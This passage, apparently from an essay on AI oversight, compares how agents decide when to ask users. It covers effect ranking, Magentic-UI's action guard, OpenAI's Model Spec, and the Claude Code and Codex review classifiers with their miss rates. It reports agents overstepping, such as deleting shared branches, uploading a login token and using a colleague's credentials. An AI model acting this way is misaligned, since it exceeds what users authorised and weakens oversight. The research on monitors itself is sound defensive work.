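| Patients' medical records become public | 2 | 95% | Yes |
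| A factory replaces a cemetery | 1 | 90% | Yes |

Sorting by size shows the operators the bacteria, the pensions and the wards, but they would object only to the bacteria. Sorting by predicted objection shows them the records, the cemetery and the drug companies. They would object to the first two, but they don't see the bacteria. With $S$ set at 500, the combined rule shows them all three effects they would object to: the bacteria, the records and the cemetery.

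The result depends on $S$. If $S$ were 150, four effects would exceed it, and the operators would have no time left for the records or the cemetery. The rule also wastes a query whenever the predictor has correctly judged a very large effect to be harmless.

This waste can be fairly small. In the better of the two rankings for Yudkowsky's ten checkers, entries 11 to 40 contained only 2.5 important effects on average, with the fewest in the last ten. If the checkers used their last ten detailed checks on the largest effects instead, they would lose less than one important effect on average. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for a guarantee about the largest changes.

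Christiano suggested a simpler safeguard, asking whenever the predictor is unsure, but this misses mistakes the predictor is confident about. In Yan's study, a language model labelled 120 software tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete things, and Yan simulated rules that banned each kind of action. The labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The 1% prediction for the soil bacteria is the same kind of mistake, and a size limit catches it because the limit doesn't depend on the predictor's confidence.

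The two scores should not be averaged into one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), a judge model reviews what coding agents have done and gives one score for how far an agent exceeded its instructions and another for how serious the consequences were. In one test, the user asks the agent to upload some code, the agent's own login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. If the agent uses them, the upload is the one the user wanted, so a measure of change would mostly miss the problem, which is that the agent acted under someone else's name. The judge scores actions afterwards, whereas a report to operators needs both scores beforehand.

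Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* supports using a learned model in this limited way. It describes systems with increasingly detailed models of their users. One of these systems models what people believe and reports where its predictions differ from what they expect, which the procedure needs in order to find unexpected effects. The page warns that a complicated learned preference system is more likely to break, but says this is less dangerous if the system only flags plans that something else produced.

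It also warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the system is almost always right and people stop checking. Operators might be tempted to skip the checks when predictions are right 99% of the time, although safety requires something more like 99.999999%. If each plan has 1,000 effects, 99% accuracy means ten wrong predictions per plan, while 99.999999% means one in every 100,000 plans. The size limit helps because it continues to trigger some queries however good the predictor seems.

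Using the predictor alongside the measure reduces missed effects only if the two miss different ones. If each independently missed 5% of disastrous effects, the two together would miss only one in 400. But their misses aren't fully independent, because both rely on the same forecast of what the plan will do. If the forecast omits an effect, the measure can't assign it a size and the predictor can't estimate the chance that people will object to it.

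## How present AI agents decide when to ask

AI agents that browse the web, write code and manage files already stop to ask their operators, the users, about some actions. As of late 2026, the best-documented agents use a language model to judge one action at a time, and none sorts a plan's effects by size.

### Critical actions

Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, proposed an early method for deciding when systems such as household robots should ask for permission. A robot that needs approval every 30 seconds saves its user little effort, so they wanted the robot to ask only about "critical" actions. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it could be, and the robot asks when the score exceeds a threshold.

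They chose potential harm because actual harm is much harder to judge. Whether it is safe to send a secret military report to "B.M." depends on who B.M. is, but a system can tell that the order is risky without knowing that. This approach causes false alarms. Their model might rate adding detergent to the laundry as risky as adding it to a salad, because both involve detergent. It could also miss an order to put a baby on the balcony in freezing weather, which contains no dangerous word. For such cases, they suggested that the operator name the people and objects the robot must always ask about.

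Setting the threshold would involve collecting actions spread evenly from harmless to very harmful and asking several people which ones need permission. The threshold would be the highest value that still flags 95% of the actions they say need it. This limits misses but not false alarms. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the robot's actions needs permission, and one in five of the actions that don't need it scores above the threshold. In 10,000 actions, the robot would ask permission for about 95 that need it and 1,980 that don't.

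*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines criticality as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes a given number of random actions in a row instead of following its usual policy. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the least room for error contained 47% of the agent's losses, so someone who supervised only those decisions could have prevented up to about half of the losses. But these losses are measured in the agent's own score, so breaking a vase would not count as critical if it didn't change the score.

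### Magentic-UI's action guard

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The system first writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and has to accept. After that, each action goes through an "action guard":

1. Developers have labelled each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
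2. If the label is "never", the action goes ahead. If it is "always", the system asks the user.
3. If the label is "maybe", a language model reads the proposed action and the history of the task. It considers whether the action could affect the user's safety or security, whether it would be hard to undo, whether it affects data, privacy or the state of the system, and whether it affects other people in any significant way.
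4. If any answer is yes, or the model is unsure, the system asks the user to approve or reject the action.

The third step is necessary because a click may open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The instructions describe the size of an action's consequences only with words such as "impactful", which the model has to interpret. The model outputs only yes or no, so the guard cannot rank actions.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 scenarios with risky requests, deceptive websites or malicious instructions, and none caused damage under the default settings. In most, the system asked the user or proposed a new plan. In one, it printed its machine's settings, which can include secret keys. This was harmless only because the machine was isolated and held no such keys. The test shows that the safeguards worked in combination, but it doesn't measure the guard's own rate of misses or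 false alarms.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. Half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, but they did want to approve actions such as payments and emails. Three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just requested, and four wanted a third option besides yes and no. Two would have liked the system to ask several questions in one interruption, as a report would.

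Magentic-UI follows a different rule and is supposed to ask for help only when it needs clarification or its other options have failed. In one test, a language model played a user who had extra information about each task. Magentic-UI asked this user for help in 10% of tasks, and the share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. Some of the gain came from the user's comments on plans and from answers the user gave when the system had none. Mozannar and colleagues chose the rule through informal testing because they had no data on when it is right to interrupt a user.

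### OpenAI's rules on side effects

Developers also train agents to follow written rules about when to ask. OpenAI (2025) included such rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Before a long task, an agent should agree with the user on which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. For example, if a user wants a business trip to London, the agent should propose the flights, the hotel area and a spending limit of $4,000 before it books anything. It must then stay within that agreement, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

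Within the agreement, the agent should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and avoid "bad surprises". These are lasting harms that the user did not expect, from actions the user may not have meant to allow. An agent asked to clean up an inbox should show the user which newsletters it plans to cancel, and archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also recommended backups and trial runs before irreversible steps.

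These rules resemble Yudkowsky's first response to the problem of follow-on effects, in which people approve some effects in advance and the system minimises the rest. They also raise the familiar problem of what counts as an effect. OpenAI's examples of side effects include the time and money it takes to generate text, so an agent that strictly minimised side effects would never reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the agent should balance this guidance against completing the task quickly and well, but does not say how much weight each should get. It adds that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

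The 2025 rules also treat asking too often as a fault. If users have to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

OpenAI has since revised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) groups the guidance under five values. One value, minimising harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

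### Models that review other models

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic introduced a second model that reviews an agent's actions, so that the user rarely has to.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's actions are reviewed. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files within the project, because the user can inspect those later. A language model classifier judges everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

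The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules, which cover risks such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation and changing shared resources. It also checks whether the user authorised that specific action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting them in bulk. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

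OpenAI's version reviews the actions of its coding agent, Codex, which works in a closed-off part of the computer called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. According to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, only the reviewer has changed, and the same actions need approval as before.

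The user had to answer three requests, instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. This is roughly Christiano's arrangement, in which the agent acts on predicted answers.

Both companies have published error rates:

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first check only | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
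| Claude Code, both checks | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% of the same actions |
| Claude Code, both checks, invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Codex, invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The 52 real cases come from sessions in which Claude Code went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. They are more realistic than invented cases, but 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

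The second check saves attention. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the first check alone would stop about nine of them, along with 850 harmless actions. With both checks, the classifier would stop about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Yudkowsky's fallback could make a similar mistake when it removes the effects that operators already seem to expect.

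Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier knows too little about the surrounding systems. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the miss rate was 81%. This figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, but ambiguous cases are where asking the user would help most.

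### What users approve

The main argument for these reviewers is that people approve requests carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as nurses and doctors respond less carefully when most alarms are false. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their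 own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, though the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

The testers would also have added little to the classifier. They rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they seem to have done worst on the commands where a second opinion mattered most. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, against 89.0% for the classifier alone.

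But the same users who approve 97% of single actions reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Some probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it would do harm. Still, the rejections show that people read plans and are willing to send them back. In the Magentic-UI study, too, many participants edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences. This suggests that users might also read a report about a whole plan, if such reports are about as rare as plans. If every plan came with 400 effects to approve, users might soon reject them as rarely as they reject single actions.

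### One action at a time

These systems differ from the fallback in what they judge and in what they tell the user:

| | Magentic-UI | Claude Code and Codex with a reviewer | Yudkowsky's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system judges | Each action | Each action that could do real damage or leaves the sandbox | Every effect of the plan |
| Reason to stop | The action may be irreversible, harmful or significant | The action is dangerous and the user has not clearly authorised it | The effect is large and the operators don't know about it |
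| Who usually decides | The user | A second model | The operators |
| What the user reads | The plan's steps, then single actions | Occasional questions | Effects, largest first |

Judging actions one at a time works well when one command does all the damage, such as by deleting a database, but it is much less suited to gradual harm, as in the water company's 200 tasks. Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's earlier commands and treats a chain of linked commands as one action, so it could detect some harms that build up within a session, but it would have no record of the previous month.

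Magentic-UI's users approve a whole plan, but the plan lists the system's actions, not their consequences. This hardly matters for a step like "find the charger on Amazon", but operators learn almost nothing about the consequences from a step like "release the cure".

Anthropic has graded actions in a way that comes closer to the fallback, although only after they were taken. It had a model use two scales from 0 to 10 to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. One scale measured severity, from an overwritten scratch file at 0 to irreversible damage to a whole company at 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The fallback depends on roughly the same two things, the size of an effect and whether the operators expect it. Harmful actions that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared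 in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing. An agent that could estimate both scores before acting would have most of the information it needs to report on its next few steps.

### Damage that a report might have prevented

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one, a user asked Claude Code to clean up old branches, and it deleted branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If Claude Code had first reported in one line that its plan would delete branches other people could be using, the user would probably have noticed the misunderstanding. Nearly any measure of a consequence's size would have ranked this one near the top.

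In another case, the agent uploaded an engineer's login token to one of the company's computing clusters. A token is a short string, so a count of changes would rank the upload very low, even though anyone who could read the token might be able to act as the engineer. Attainable utility could easily miss the upload too, because it measures what the agent can do, and the agent already had the token. A rule against exposing login details catches the upload without measuring its impact.

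The actions that the classifier stopped inside Anthropic show the same split. In one case, Claude Code tried to stop programs across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and to delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Ranking the stopped actions by size would put this one first. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead, which would have changed little except who could read the report. In a third, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. As with the office robot's master key, a measure that counts gains in ability could catch this, as long as its goals include things that only an administrator can do.

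### Checking consequences first

Claude Code's reviewer, a classifier, checks some consequences before an action runs. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script would do, even if the command looks harmless. Anthropic now gives the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, so it can tell what would be lost. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private.

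All of these checks cover only an action's immediate effects. As of late 2026, no major developer seems to have described an agent that predicts the effects of its whole plan and shows them to the user ranked by size. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is still the filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, which lists a command's changes after a trial run.

### Recovering from harm

Some harms will get past any check. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a software company's official server. Attackers have taken over the server, and the update adds the computer to a network they use for attacks. Every step looks safe, so the danger would not appear in an approval request or a report on predicted effects.

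Li and colleagues studied what an agent should do once it has caused harm. It could disconnect the computer, remove the update, restore a backup, or erase the disk and start again. These options differ in speed and thoroughness, and some do further damage. Erasing the disk, for instance, could destroy the user's files.

The researchers collected 1,130 judgements in which people compared two recovery plans for the same incident. People tended to prefer quick fixes aimed at the main problem, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. But they often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Operators choosing a recovery plan may disagree just as much, so it helps to settle in advance who decides.

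The researchers then trained a model on these judgements and used it to choose among an agent's proposed recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 computer tasks that begin after something has gone wrong. Based on human ratings, the agent with this model scored 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent, which means people would prefer its recoveries about 67% of the time. It scored 45 points higher than an agent that followed a written list of criteria, a preference rate of about 56%.

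The study assumes that something has already detected the harm, but many of the coding agents in Zhong and colleagues' public reports failed to detect harm.
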